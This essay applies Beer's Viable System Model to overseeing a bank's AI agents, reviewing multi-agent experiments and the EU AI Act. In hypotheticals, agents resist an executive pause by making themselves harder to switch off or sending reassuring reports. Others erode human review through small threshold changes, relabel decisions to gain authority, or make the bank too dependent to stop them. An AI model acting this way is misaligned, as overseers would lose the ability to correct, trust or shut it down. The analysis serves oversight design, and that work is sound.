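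The relationship between officials and compliance units was often adversarial. Some officials reported reducing the scope of their projects before the compliance units saw them. Staff outside the digital departments had little time or technical training, and saw overseeing imperfect tools as one more burden. Officials who had worked in steering teams that included compliance experts reported better results.

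Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents will make these problems worse by producing far more events than a separate unit can discuss. They recommend central coordination, with most of the oversight done in the departments that use the agents. The interviews concerned digital projects in general, so the conclusion about agents is an inference. All six officials came from one country and had taken the same course on AI, which Schmitz coordinated. The problem they describe is plausible, but the study doesn't show how common it is.

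### Dividing oversight by level

Beer's principle of recursion leads to a similar arrangement, in which each level of an organisation regulates its own work and passes up only what it can't settle. Telukunta and colleagues call this federated supervision. Each department runs the whole oversight loop for its own agents, within limits the company sets.

Suppose the bank groups its 40 teams into eight departments and lowers the filter's threshold so that it flags 1,000 cases a day, or 25 per team. Each team's overseer settles four in five of these, which leaves 200. The departments settle four in five of the rest, so 40 reach the five central reviewers. The reviewers now have time for problems that no single team can see, such as one team marking cases as urgent and another paying urgent cases without approval.

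The two lower levels still examine a total of 1,200 cases a day, which takes the equivalent of 20 full-time people at 60 cases each. Agents could do some of this work, but if they run on the same model as the case agents, they will probably share many of their blind spots.

Each of the two lower levels can also settle a serious case it should have passed up. If each does this with 5 per cent of the serious cases it receives, about 10 per cent of flagged serious cases never reach the central reviewers. Managers may also play down bad news about their own departments. An organisation that divides its oversight therefore needs a way for urgent signals to skip the lower levels.

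### The alarm channel

At the bank, any agent, employee or customer should be able to raise an alarm, as should ordinary programs that monitor a few vital measures. An agent should not need its orchestrator's permission to do so, because the orchestrator may be the problem. Some of the agents at OpenAI saw no way to report what was happening and did not look for one, so the bank should give every agent a reporting tool and explain when to use it. The bank can't assume that agents will use the tool, so it also needs the monitoring programs.

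A program can detect a pattern that no agent regards as an emergency. In the login anomaly incident, the total number of lockouts seems excessive even though each one seems reasonable. Telukunta and colleagues would send an alert about that total straight to the accountable executive.

Suppose agents raise a false alarm in one case in 10,000. The executive would receive two a day, or 730 a year. If the bank had two real emergencies a year, more than 99 per cent of alarms would be false, and the executive would soon stop answering.

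A single alarm should go at once to a duty officer outside the teams' chain of command, who can pause a team and call the executive. The bank could instead wake the executive only when three alarms arrive within the same hour. If false alarms were independent and spread evenly over day and night, they would wake the executive less than once a year. But agents running on one model may misread the same event together, so false alarms will cluster. The rule would also suppress a true warning if only one agent had noticed the problem.

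**Alarm floods.** One fault can set off thousands of alarms. Software can pass on the first and attach a running count of the rest. It should do this separately for each kind of alarm, so that an alarm about missing money still gets through during a flood of lockout alarms. Otherwise, an attacker could set off harmless alarms to hide a theft.

An alarm is of little use if the agents it monitors decide what it measures. Kellogg's agent Strix records its own "wins" in a file, and a lack of recent wins is supposed to show that it is heading in a bad direction. Strix cannot alter old entries, but it chooses what counts as a win. A separate agent checks every message Strix sends for certain kinds of bad behaviour, such as idle questions that prolong a conversation. This check is more independent, but its warnings go to Strix, which decides whether to change.

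At the bank, the sensors should read account balances and customer complaints directly, and the agents should not be able to change the measures, the thresholds or the list of people to call. A sensor can also fail silently, but if it sends a test signal every hour, a missing signal serves as an alarm.

Someone also has to respond, so the software could automatically pause the affected team if the duty officer hasn't done so within ten minutes. Across the whole bank, agents work around the clock and settle about 140 cases every ten minutes.

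### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, a category that covers certain sensitive uses and certain regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text of the law, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

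- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

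Article 14 doesn't require a person to review every decision, and it sets no maximum number of agents per overseer. Telukunta and colleagues suggest that regulators ask companies for the calculations behind the oversight inequality. That would be a reasonable way to question the bank about its five reviewers, but the inequality isn't in the law, and the figures would still be proxies.

The requirement is not yet in force. Telukunta and colleagues give August 2026 as its starting date, but an amending law published on EUR-Lex has postponed it. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. An agent that decides who gets a loan would probably fall under the earlier date, while one that replaces lost cards may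 not be covered at all.

Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An AI organisation may replace its models and procedures many times, so the bank would have to judge each time whether the exemption had ended.

Companies also have few official standards to design against. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. The others were still in development.

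## Is there evidence that these functions are needed?

With so few official standards to follow, the bank might use Beer's functions as a checklist and appoint an agent to each one. Whether this would make its AI organisation more governable depends on three separate claims:

- Somebody or something has to perform each function, or the organisation will eventually fail.
- Each function needs its own component, such as an agent with no other job.
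- Giving a component the name of a function changes what the organisation does.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a small shop needs someone to watch its competitors, but the owner can do this between customers. Evidence of what organisations do now is also different from evidence of what they need. The surveys by Telukunta and colleagues suggest that few companies monitor how their agents affect one another, but not that monitoring would have helped them.

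### Who tests the finished program?

The most direct evidence on separate components comes from *Aligning AI Teams* by Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026). They asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average.

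No program could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so treating just 27 patients and discharging the other 73 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals, so they had to decide how much safety to give up.

In each team, a project manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

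In a second task, agents wrote a program that recommended 50 of 90 news articles. Half of the articles were misinformation, and these tended to be the most popular. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on this task, so a model's result on one task did not predict its result on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to improve the teams. In one version, the manager made one of the eight coders responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed it to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing the work. The table gives the estimated improvement in percentage points over an ordinary team, across all five models.

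| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Reduction in misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The group chat's result on sepsis and the safety lead's result on news could be due to chance. Only the lead and document together worked fairly reliably on both tasks. On sepsis, having agents review each part of the program did not reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either.

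The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. They had a Claude model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. After they accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage over the team shrank from 24.1 points to 3.9. The same adjustment reduced the safety lead's gain by 76 per cent, but the document's by only 6 per cent. The document probably worked by making agents more cautious about their own parts.

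Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the three behaviours, so these percentages don't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. In the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16 per cent of the single agent's advantage.

In Beer's terms, the safety lead combined audit with control, because it could test the finished program and order or make changes. A single agent often did both without any title. The sepsis results therefore support the claim that somebody has to check the work as a whole, and they suggest that dividing the work makes it more important to say who. They don't show that the checker must have no other job, and they can't separate the effect of the title from that of the duty and authority that came with it.

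Teams also wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients, such as one trying to get around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams with an added ethics lead from outside the chain of command scored better on ethics than a single agent. But for most of the other models, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller to begin with. All these jobs were short, so they provide no evidence about anticipation or about keeping to a purpose for months.

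### One sentence or a whole procedure

An agent can also check its own work. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) tested whether written governance instructions improve single agents. They drew on 321 sources to design a framework for companies of agents, then condensed part of it into a procedure of about 5,200 characters. They gave agents this procedure before tasks from CHI-Bench, a set of 75 administrative jobs in healthcare.

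The table gives the results for Qwen3.6, a fairly small model, on 20 of these tasks.

| Added instructions | Average score (0 to 1) | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.431 | 2 |
| Full procedure | 0.393 | 1 |
| Procedure cut to about 1,200 characters | 0.478 | 2 |
| One sentence on checking that changes were saved | 0.590 | 4 |

Weaker models often made a change and moved on without confirming that the software had saved it. The single sentence addressed this fault. Johnson and Naimi think the full procedure did worse because it competed with the task for the model's limited capacity. With only 20 tasks, the difference between two and four completed could easily be due to chance.

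The full procedure was more useful to some stronger models. On requests for an insurer's approval before treatment, it raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 24 to 40 per cent, and both Gemini 3.1 Pro's and Kimi 2.7-code's from 12 to 32 per cent. But when Gemini judged such requests on the insurer's behalf, the procedure lowered its average score by 0.248. GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores barely changed in any of the three types of task. General spare capacity can't explain why Gemini improved at making requests but got worse at judging them.

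Specific instructions worked better than general ones. Johnson and Naimi gave Opus 4.8 a description of what each finished case had to contain, based on that case's policy and on published standards. Its single-attempt success rate on approval requests then rose to 68 per cent.

Permission to override a tool was not always enough to make a model do so. In some cases, a tool recommended submitting a request although the record contained a reason not to. One model overrode the tool every time, while another followed it every time, even after the prompt explicitly permitted overriding it. Johnson and Naimi think this was partly because of how the prompt was arranged.

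These experiments fully tested only 8 of the framework's 26 components and partly tested 4 more. They left out human approval and rules enforced by software, so they provide more evidence about instructions than about organisations. The bank would still be wise to test its instructions on each type of case, and again whenever it changes models.

### Do agents need assigned roles?

Beer's functions do not require fixed jobs, and Dochkina (2026) found in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* that agents can do better without fixed jobs. The study covers about 25,000 task runs with 4 to 256 agents and mainly compares four ways of dividing the work.

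| Arrangement | What agents know when they start | Pilot score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, self-chosen roles | The finished work of every agent before them | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator assigns roles | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Agents announce their intentions first | What the others intend to do | 0.510 | Not reported |
| Near-total autonomy | Roles that agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 | Not reported |

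The pilot used eight agents on GPT-4.1-mini, and the later test used 16 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate model scored the work from 0.25 to 1. In the later test, agents that chose their own roles in a fixed order scored 14 per cent higher than agents with a coordinator. The difference was 12 per cent on two other models. In the pilot, agents that chose roles in a fixed order scored 44 per cent higher than agents with near-total autonomy, which tended to duplicate one another's roles.

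Groups of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names during the study, which counts against the idea that every function needs a permanent, named holder. The functions themselves may still be necessary, because the fixed order helped coordinate the agents, and the experimenter supplied both that order and the mission.

Agents in the fixed order chose their own roles and also saw finished work before they started, while the coordinator's agents all worked at the same time. The better scores may come from that extra information rather than from the freedom to choose a role. A fairer test would have a coordinator assign each role after seeing the previous agent's work.

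Dochkina concludes that weaker models need fixed roles. In a test with eight agents, free choice of roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered that of GLM-5, an open model, from 0.574 to 0.519. But GLM-5 is one of the two models that did 12 per cent better when agents chose their own roles and worked in a fixed order. Whether it needs fixed roles therefore seems to depend on how the agents are otherwise organised.

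All the tasks were artificial, and no human judged the results. The scores measured the quality of the work, not whether people could correct or stop the agents. If roles at the bank changed with every task, staff investigating an old mistake might struggle to find out who had been responsible for checking the work.

### Modules that never affect the output

A component can have a suitable name, run without errors and still have no effect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, examined an agent program whose documentation listed 25 modules named after abilities such as causal reasoning and self-awareness. For each module, they traced what it computed and whether the result reached the program's output.

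In 18 modules, it never did. Four others contributed only decorative text or data that nothing used. Two did real work, but the program discarded it or replaced it with a fake success. One called a language model but ignored seven results it had already computed. None of the 25 influenced the program's decisions.

One module was supposed to filter incoming signals. Emergency signals among them should have triggered a check against the program's constitution, but they never did. An alarm channel at the bank could fail in the same way if the software recorded every alarm but notified nobody.

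The researchers followed up with experiments on 11 of the modules and on one from a second program. They wrote down 61 predictions beforehand, and 53 proved correct. They also fixed five defects in a planning module that had solved only 1 of 36 test problems, and it then solved all 36. A component that has no effect may therefore be badly connected rather than useless.

The study examined only one program, which the researchers do not present as typical. AI agents made the initial judgements about the modules, and nobody measured how consistent those judgements were. The modules were also parts of a single agent system rather than members of an organisation. But the study still shows that a module's name is not evidence that it performs the function it is named after.

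The bank could test anticipation in a similar way. In a copy of its system, staff could double the forecast number of disputes and see whether control decides differently. A language model's output varies from run to run, so the test also needs pairs of runs with identical forecasts. If decisions differ in 12 of 100 pairs with identical forecasts and in 45 of 100 pairs with different forecasts, the forecast probably affects the decision. If both figures are about 12, control is not using it.

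### What would count against Beer's claim?

Beer claimed that his five functions are necessary and sufficient for viability, which is a much stronger claim than anything these experiments tested. An organisation that lasted without one of the functions would disprove it, and so would one that had all five, properly connected, and still failed.

His admission that the number five is arbitrary does not by itself weaken the claim. Someone could merge coordination with control and count four functions, as long as the combined function still covered both. But flexible boundaries make the claim harder to test. If a firm seems to manage without coordination, a defender can reply that the coordination came from its control function or its employees' good habits.

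Beer thought such a model must be open to refutation, since nobody can prove it, and he kept testing it on more systems. He reported finding the same relations in steelworks, banks, ports and governments, and said that a colleague had found them in honeybee colonies and cells.

These examples are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Beer himself pointed out that some transformation can map any system onto any other. He recalled Ashby's joke that the Rock of Gibraltar is a good model of the brain if you care only about its extension in space and time. A successful mapping means little unless the analyst decided beforehand what would count as failure. Beer kept no systematic archive of his applications, and Schwaninger and Scheef (2016), in *A Test of the Viable System Model*, knew of no published account of an unsuccessful application.

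Beer also insisted that a model applies only under stated conditions. For example, a person dies in a box without air, but this doesn't refute an account of how people stay alive. This restriction is reasonable if the conditions are stated in advance. Otherwise, a defender of the model could blame the environment whenever an organisation with all five functions collapsed.

### Surveys of companies

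Schwaninger and Scheef tried to refute the model with a survey. They collected 261 usable questionnaires, mostly from senior managers, at a business congress in Austria. Respondents described how well their firms performed each function and placed their firms' culture on scales such as "open" to "closed" and "adaptive" to "unadaptive". The researchers used these culture ratings as a stand-in for viability.

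Operations, coordination, anticipation and policy each had a positive association with this measure. Control had a slightly negative association overall and a clearly negative one among firms with fewer than 50 people. Schwaninger and Scheef could not separate audit from control statistically, so they combined the two. They suggest that control still matters but has taken new forms, such as teams, which their questions missed. This may be true, but this kind of explanation could protect the model from any result.

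The survey can't show that any function is necessary. Its main analysis adds up the contributions of the functions, roughly as

viability = a + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + b₃f₃ + b₄f₄ + b₅f₅

where each f is the strength of a function and each b is its weight. In such a formula, an excellent policy function can make up for missing anticipation. If every function is necessary, nothing can make up for a missing one.

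Suppose two firms rate their functions from 0 to 4. One scores 3 on all five, and the other scores 4, 4, 4, 3 and 0. Their averages are equal, but Beer's claim implies that the second firm is in much more danger. Schwaninger and Scheef checked whether uneven scores went with a worse culture and found no significant effect. On average, the firms also had fewer than one function scoring above 3 on the survey's five-point scale, yet all were still in business. This doesn't refute Beer, because a weak function is not the same as an absent one, but it suggests that firms can survive for some time with weak versions of most functions.

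Pfiffner (2017), in *System viability of organizations and the aetiology of organizational crisis*, surveyed 135 institutions and found that those lacking the model's conditions were much more likely to be in crisis. This fits Beer's claim better than the culture scores do, because crisis is closer to failure. However, a crisis can damage planning and coordination, and people in a failing organisation may judge its management more harshly. To find out which comes first, researchers would have to assess organisations while they were healthy and then follow them for years.

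### Does the model explain every failure?

After a failure, an analyst can nearly always find some function that worked badly. If small disputes from customers' AI assistants overwhelmed the bank, the analyst could blame anticipation for missing the trend, control for adding no capacity, or the alarm channel for carrying no warning. If the bank survived, the analyst could say that someone had performed the missing function informally. The model would fit either outcome, so it could not predict which would happen. A reading of the OpenAI message board in Beer's terms has this weakness, because everyone already knows how the incident ended.

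Beer said that an organisation can exist without being viable, because its days might be numbered or it might survive only at enormous cost. He also said that an experienced user of his model could identify about half a dozen causes of concern within a day or so, often ones that staff had deliberately hidden. If so, the model can be useful for diagnosis, but finding hidden problems quickly does not show that they would have caused a failure.

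Beer also suggested that a team of "organizational pathologists" should rush to failing organisations, try to save them and, if they could not, investigate before the people involved rewrote history. This would preserve better evidence but still leave out organisations that had the same weaknesses and survived.

A fairer test would be to give analysts the records of 40 organisations, half of which later failed, without telling them which. The analysts would name the likely failures and the function responsible for each. If they got about 20 of the 40 right, they would have done no better than chance. A second group should make the same predictions from ordinary financial figures, since Beer's model is useful for prediction only if it improves on the predictions people can already make.

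Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, is sympathetic to the model but accepts that it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute it for a social organisation, because so many other conditions affect whether the organisation survives.

### Power and freedom

Other critics accept that the model may work but worry about who would benefit. Chile is their main example because Flores wrote to Beer proposing to put Beer's ideas into practice on a national scale, as Medina (2012) recounts in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*. In 1973, John Adams called the result "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny". He argued that it would work equally well for a slave and his master.

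In 1981, the philosopher Werner Ulrich made a more careful version of the argument, which Thomas quotes at length. Ulrich distinguished between a system's ability to keep itself stable and its members' ability to choose their own aims and take responsibility for them. In his view, Beer's model explained how a system stays stable but left out its members' ability to choose. Project Cybersyn might have helped Chilean workers produce more, but it would not have given them more say over what they were working for.

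Thomas, following the philosopher A. J. Ayer, replies that freedom depends on how easily people can get what they want, how wide their choices are, and who sets the limits. Allende's coalition estimated that half a million Chilean families were homeless and that half of all children under 15 were malnourished. For these people, higher production could mean more freedom, even if their workplaces did not become more democratic.

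On who sets the limits, Thomas argues that the model is free of values and can't be held responsible for how a government uses it. He judges the government separately, by Karl Popper's test of whether citizens can remove their rulers without bloodshed. Allende had been elected and, on the historical record, believed in Chile's democratic institutions.

This is a good defence of Allende, but making it means conceding much of Ulrich's point. If the model is free of values, we can't use it to distinguish an organisation that answers to the people it affects from one that doesn't. Beer's remark that people may leave an oppressive system is little help to people who have nowhere to go.

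The same limit applies to an AI organisation, so a bank that used Beer's functions as its only checklist could end up with agents that are viable but not governable. It would also have to settle questions outside the model, such as who can overrule the policy function and how a customer can challenge a decision.

### Removing one function at a time

None of the four studies of AI systems tests what happens when a long-running organisation loses a function. Researchers could test this by building a simulated version of the bank with all of Beer's functions and running it for two simulated years, replacing agents and upgrading models along the way as a real organisation would. They would then run copies that each lacked one function, and put every copy through the same planned events.

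| Function removed | How to remove it | Planned event | What should go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Turn off locks and notices of new procedures | Two teams receive the same dispute | The bank pays twice |
| Control | Freeze every team's size and budget | A payment failure brings 6,000 extra cases | Urgent cases wait while other teams are idle |
| Audit | Let no agent compare reports with accounts | Failed refunds appear as successful | Customers remain unpaid |
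| Anticipation | Block outside information that no current case needs | Disputes from AI assistants grow by 3 per cent a week | The bank runs out of capacity without warning |
| Policy | Remove the charter and let nobody settle conflicts between aims | Fast closure begins to conflict with fairness | Different teams serve different aims |
| Alarm channel | Send every warning through the orchestrator | The orchestrator develops a fault | People learn of it too late |

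Filling in the last column beforehand answers much of the objection that Beer's model fits anything. His division of functions would look doubtful if removing audit did no harm when refunds failed, or if it harmed coordination just as much.

Every copy should use the same total amount of computing. Suppose a run may use a billion tokens, and audit normally takes 50 million. The copy without audit should be able to use those 50 million to settle cases. Otherwise, it might do worse only because it had less computing. If it does better overall, the tokens were more useful for settling cases than for audit in that setting.

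Two further versions of each copy would test the claims about components and names separately. In one, the case agents share the function, and no component has it as a separate job. If this version does as well as the full organisation, the function doesn't need its own component. In the other, the named component does its usual work, but the rest of the organisation never receives its results. If this version does as badly as the copy without the function, the name and the activity contribute nothing by themselves.

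Removing an agent is not enough to remove its function, because other agents may take it over. Dochkina removed agents, including the best-connected ones, from groups of 32, and the quality of the groups' work recovered within one round. To remove a function, researchers would therefore have to block access to the tools and information it requires, as Waites did by hiding sources from the Critic. They should also search the logs for agents that found another way to do the job. If agents often did, this would suggest that the function is needed but that nobody has to assign it.

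The researchers should measure governability separately from success. At set times, people would try to find out why the agents made a decision, reverse a faulty procedure, change the bank's purpose, and stop one team. A copy of the bank without an alarm channel might make just as much money but take much longer to stop.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If the full organisation survives in 80 per cent of runs and a copy without anticipation in 50 per cent, about 39 runs of each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Testing the full organisation and six copies would take 273 runs. If survival fell only to 70 per cent, about 290 runs of each version would be needed, or more than 2,000 in total, before correcting for multiple comparisons.

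Removing functions one at a time could miss those that compensate for each other. For example, audit might catch most of the problems that a missing alarm channel lets through, and vice versa. Testing every pair of the six functions would add 15 versions. Policy is also hard to remove completely, because developers train models to hold some values, which agents keep when the charter is gone.

Even a perfect result would apply only to one kind of organisation over two years, and it couldn't show that Beer's functions are sufficient. To test sufficiency, researchers would have to confirm that the full organisation performs every function, using criteria set in advance, and then examine the runs in which it still failed.

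## Should agents or people hold anticipation and policy?

An experiment on Beer's functions would have to measure governability separately from survival because the two can conflict. An organisation that foresees threats and protects its identity will probably last longer, but it may also come to treat the people who correct it as a threat.

### Overseers as a disturbance

Asymmetric Leadership's *Limitations with Viable Systems Modeling* (2023) points out that autopoiesis is central to Beer's model. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used this word for the way a living thing continually produces itself. On this view, an enterprise works to preserve its own organisation.

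Suppose an anticipation agent at the bank ranks threats by the number of cases each would leave unsettled. A one-day server failure would leave 20,000, and the agent puts the chance of one this month at 10 per cent, so the expected loss is 2,000 cases. The executives are also unhappy about recent refunds, and the agent sees a 30 per cent chance that they will pause every team for three days. That would leave 60,000 cases unsettled, so the expected loss is 18,000 and the pause ranks first. The agent's job is to propose ways of avoiding the threats it ranks, so it might suggest spreading the work over more systems so that no single switch stops everything, or sending the executives more reassuring reports. This could happen even if the agent had no wish to survive, because it counts a pause as a loss.

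Ashby's law makes no exception for legitimate interference. An order to stop is a disturbance like any other unless the designer treats it differently.

The bank could leave authorised pauses out of the count. The agents would then gain nothing by preventing a pause, but they might gain by provoking one in a week that was going to look bad. It seems safer to let agents forecast fraud, demand and changes in the law, but leave all forecasting and planning about how to inspect, pause and replace the agents to people.

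### Judging a purpose by results

Beer's dictum that the purpose of a system is what it does can help people notice when an organisation has begun to serve itself. In *The Heart of Enterprise*, he applied it to a car company that moved spare parts slowly between repair shops. The company may have seen this as a way to tie up less money in parts, but Beer, who was waiting for his car, saw a system for not supplying them. He accepted that observers attribute purposes to systems, so people can't use the dictum to settle whose description is right.

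Disagreement between observers can be a symptom of an organisational disorder. *Identification Of Organisational Pathologies* (Cardoso-Castro and Espinosa, 2019) describes a class of disorders that concern how an organisation sees what it does and how its stakeholders see it. The bank could ask its agents, executives and customers the same question and compare their answers. The agents' answers would be the least informative, because the agents have all read the charter and may repeat what it says.

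The bank can learn more about the agents' purpose from decisions in which helping customers would shrink the organisation. Suppose a quarter of disputed payments come from one confusing line on card statements. Rewording the line would help customers and remove a quarter of the card teams' work. If the agents have had the data for months and never suggested this, but have asked five times for a larger budget, their purpose may no longer be the one in the charter. *The Viable System Model and the Taxonomy of Organizational Pathologies* covers the extreme case, a unit that serves only its own continuation, which Pérez Ríos calls an "autopoietic beast". One missed suggestion could be an oversight, so the bank would need to find a pattern.

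### Four ways to divide authority

The table applies the four tests of governability to four arrangements. The entries are judgements, since nobody has compared the arrangements in an experiment.

| Arrangement | Finding out what happens and why | Correcting a part | Changing the purpose | Stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide policy, agents advise | Clear who decided, less clear what shaped the advice | Reliable but slow | Direct | Direct |
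| Agents develop their own values under feedback | Records show each change, but not its later effects | By feedback, with uncertain results | Weak, since agents may return to old values | Needs a switch that agents can't reach |
| Three rings of decisions | Good for standards, weaker for frequent small changes | Fast for procedures, slower for standards | Direct, if people can rewrite the mission | Direct, if agents can't alter the switch |
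| Operating unit inside a human organisation | As good as the parent's audit | Parent can change resources and permissions | As clear as the parent's own purpose | Direct, until the parent can't manage without the unit |

### People decide and agents advise

If agents only advise on policy, an accountable person makes every decision about purpose, and no agent has to agree before the purpose changes. The bank also knows who must answer for a bad decision.

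The weakness is that people may approve policies without really choosing them. Telukunta and colleagues call oversight "ceremonial" when it exists in form only. Suppose there are 40 plausible ways to handle disputes from customers' AI assistants, and an agent puts three of them before the executives. Choosing one option from 40 takes about 5.3 bits of information (log₂ 40), and choosing one from three takes about 1.6. By this measure, the agent makes about 70 per cent of the choice when it draws up the shortlist.

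Cardoso-Castro and Espinosa suggest finding such advisers by combining Beer's model with a map of who communicates with whom. Betweenness, one measure from such a map, is high for a member who lies on the shortest path between many others. If nearly everything the executives know about the 40 teams reaches them through one briefing agent, that agent holds much of the policy function, whatever its title. Executives can reduce its influence by reading some original cases and writing down their own preferred option before they see the agent's.

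This arrangement is also slow. If the executives meet once a week, a question waits three and a half days on average, during which the agents settle 70,000 cases. The bank therefore needs an interim rule, such as choosing the course that is easiest to reverse.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) argues that confining AI to advice leads to an impasse, as does letting it act without a framework. It proposes that people set the organisation's rules and decide on acts that commit the organisation. In the book's example, an employee called Camille used to spend the night before a sales peak comparing logs. She now writes the policies that limit the agents, gets others to co-sign them, reviews what the agents have done, and decides on the acts that commit the company. The book acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the benefits.

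### Agents develop their own values

Kellogg gives agents much more freedom. The method is to write a first draft of an agent's character and values, explain the work, let the agent rewrite its own memory, and give it plenty of feedback on real tasks. Kellogg believes that people can't control such agents the way they control software and can only "meta-control" them through their values.

The best argument for this is that no charter can cover every situation. An agent that has learned from hundreds of corrected decisions may treat a bereaved customer better than one that has only a rule about bereavement. Kellogg also reports that agents built this way can work on hard problems for days at a time.

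But Kellogg's explanation of how an agent's values settle suggests that people would struggle to change them. Kellogg compares a language model to a muffin tin, in which each cup is a stable combination of identity, purpose and values. Training fixes the cups, and the written values only determine which cup the agent falls into. As the agent edits its memory, it sinks deeper into that cup, whose values eventually displace any written values that don't fit.

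Kellogg developed this idea with Strix and has not tested it rigorously. If it is right, the bank's agents could gradually reverse the board's edits to their values. A new model would also have different cups, so an upgrade could change the agents' values even if nobody edited them.

Feedback can also teach an agent to please whoever provides it. *Pathways to AGI* interprets persistent flattery by AI products as a weak policy function, where pleasing the user has replaced a stable identity. At the bank, 1,000 agents learning from different people could end up with 1,000 versions of the bank's values. If the agents kept their memory in Git, as Kellogg's do, staff could see every edit and restore an earlier version, but they would still have to work out which edits had caused the problem.

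Kellogg has to log in by hand every week to keep Strix running, so Strix would stop if Kellogg did nothing. This is a useful safeguard, though apparently an accidental one. Most off switches work only if someone notices a problem and acts, whereas a permission that expires unless a person renews it also protects against problems that nobody has noticed.

### Three rings

Dochkina proposes dividing decisions into three rings. The last column applies the proposal to the bank.

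| Ring | Contents | Who decides | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Mission, values, and agents' right not to take part | People only | Fairness comes before cost |
| Standards | Metrics, governance and audit | The system proposes, people approve | How to measure a fair settlement |
| Protocols | Coordination settings, batch sizes and thresholds | The system alone, using controlled comparisons | How many cases an agent collects at once |

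Control shifts gradually from people to agents as decisions move from "why" to "how". This saves people's limited attention for the few decisions whose errors would spread through the whole system, and lets agents adjust a queue within minutes. Dochkina calls the framework a theoretical model, and the role experiments behind it did not test it as a way of governing.

The main difficulty is that a decision about "how" can change what the organisation is for, or who can correct it. Suppose the bank treats the threshold for sending cases to a human reviewer as a protocol. The agents compare two thresholds and find that customers get faster answers when fewer cases go to people, so they adopt the higher threshold and run another comparison. If each of ten comparisons cuts referrals by 10 per cent, referrals fall from 300 a day to about 105 (300 × 0.9¹⁰), although nobody has approved a reduction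 in human review.

The bank should therefore classify a setting by what it can affect. A person should approve any change that could alter what customers are entitled to, which cases reach a person, which records are kept or how staff stop the agents. A person should also approve moving a decision from one ring to another, because the agents could otherwise give themselves more authority by relabelling it.

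Because the system proposes its own measures of success, agents might favour measures on which they do well, even when acting in good faith. The bank could have an auditor or a customer group propose some of the measures instead.

Dochkina calls the core "immutable", but for the organisation to remain governable, people must be able to change the core and agents must not. The right not to take part also needs a limit. In Dochkina's experiments, agents running on a Claude model declined to contribute 8.6 per cent of the time when they judged that they had too little to add. A case agent could reasonably do that, or refuse a harmful task, but it should not be able to opt out of an audit or an order to stop.

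### A unit inside a human organisation

Beer's principle of recursion suggests treating the AI organisation as one operating unit of the bank. It would have its own coordination, control and local anticipation, and could set local policies within those of the bank. This is possible under the conditions Reid and colleagues describe, where one organisation specifies every agent's objectives and permissions, controls the systems the agents run on, and oversees the agents as a whole.

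Beer's theory supports this arrangement most strongly. Corfield (2023), in *Stafford Beer*, quotes the law that a viable system should give its parts maximum autonomy "short of threatening the integrity of the whole". *Pathways to AGI* explains the rule: a wholly autonomous unit would not belong to the larger system, and a unit with no real autonomy would make the larger system unmanageable. The bank also has a board, auditors and legal duties in place, so it doesn't have to invent a source of authority for its agents.

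Beer saw how this balance fails when one company buys another. The buyer promises to respect the new subsidiary's autonomy. Beer called this promise "poppycock", because connecting the two firms inevitably takes some freedom from the subsidiary. But if the buyer leaves the subsidiary all its freedom, the subsidiary is likely to take over the buyer. The AI organisation could take over the bank in a similar way without breaking a rule. After a few years, only the agents may know how disputes work, and the bank's budgets may be based on the agents' forecasts. The bank would then depend on the agents too much to dare stop them, even though it legally could.

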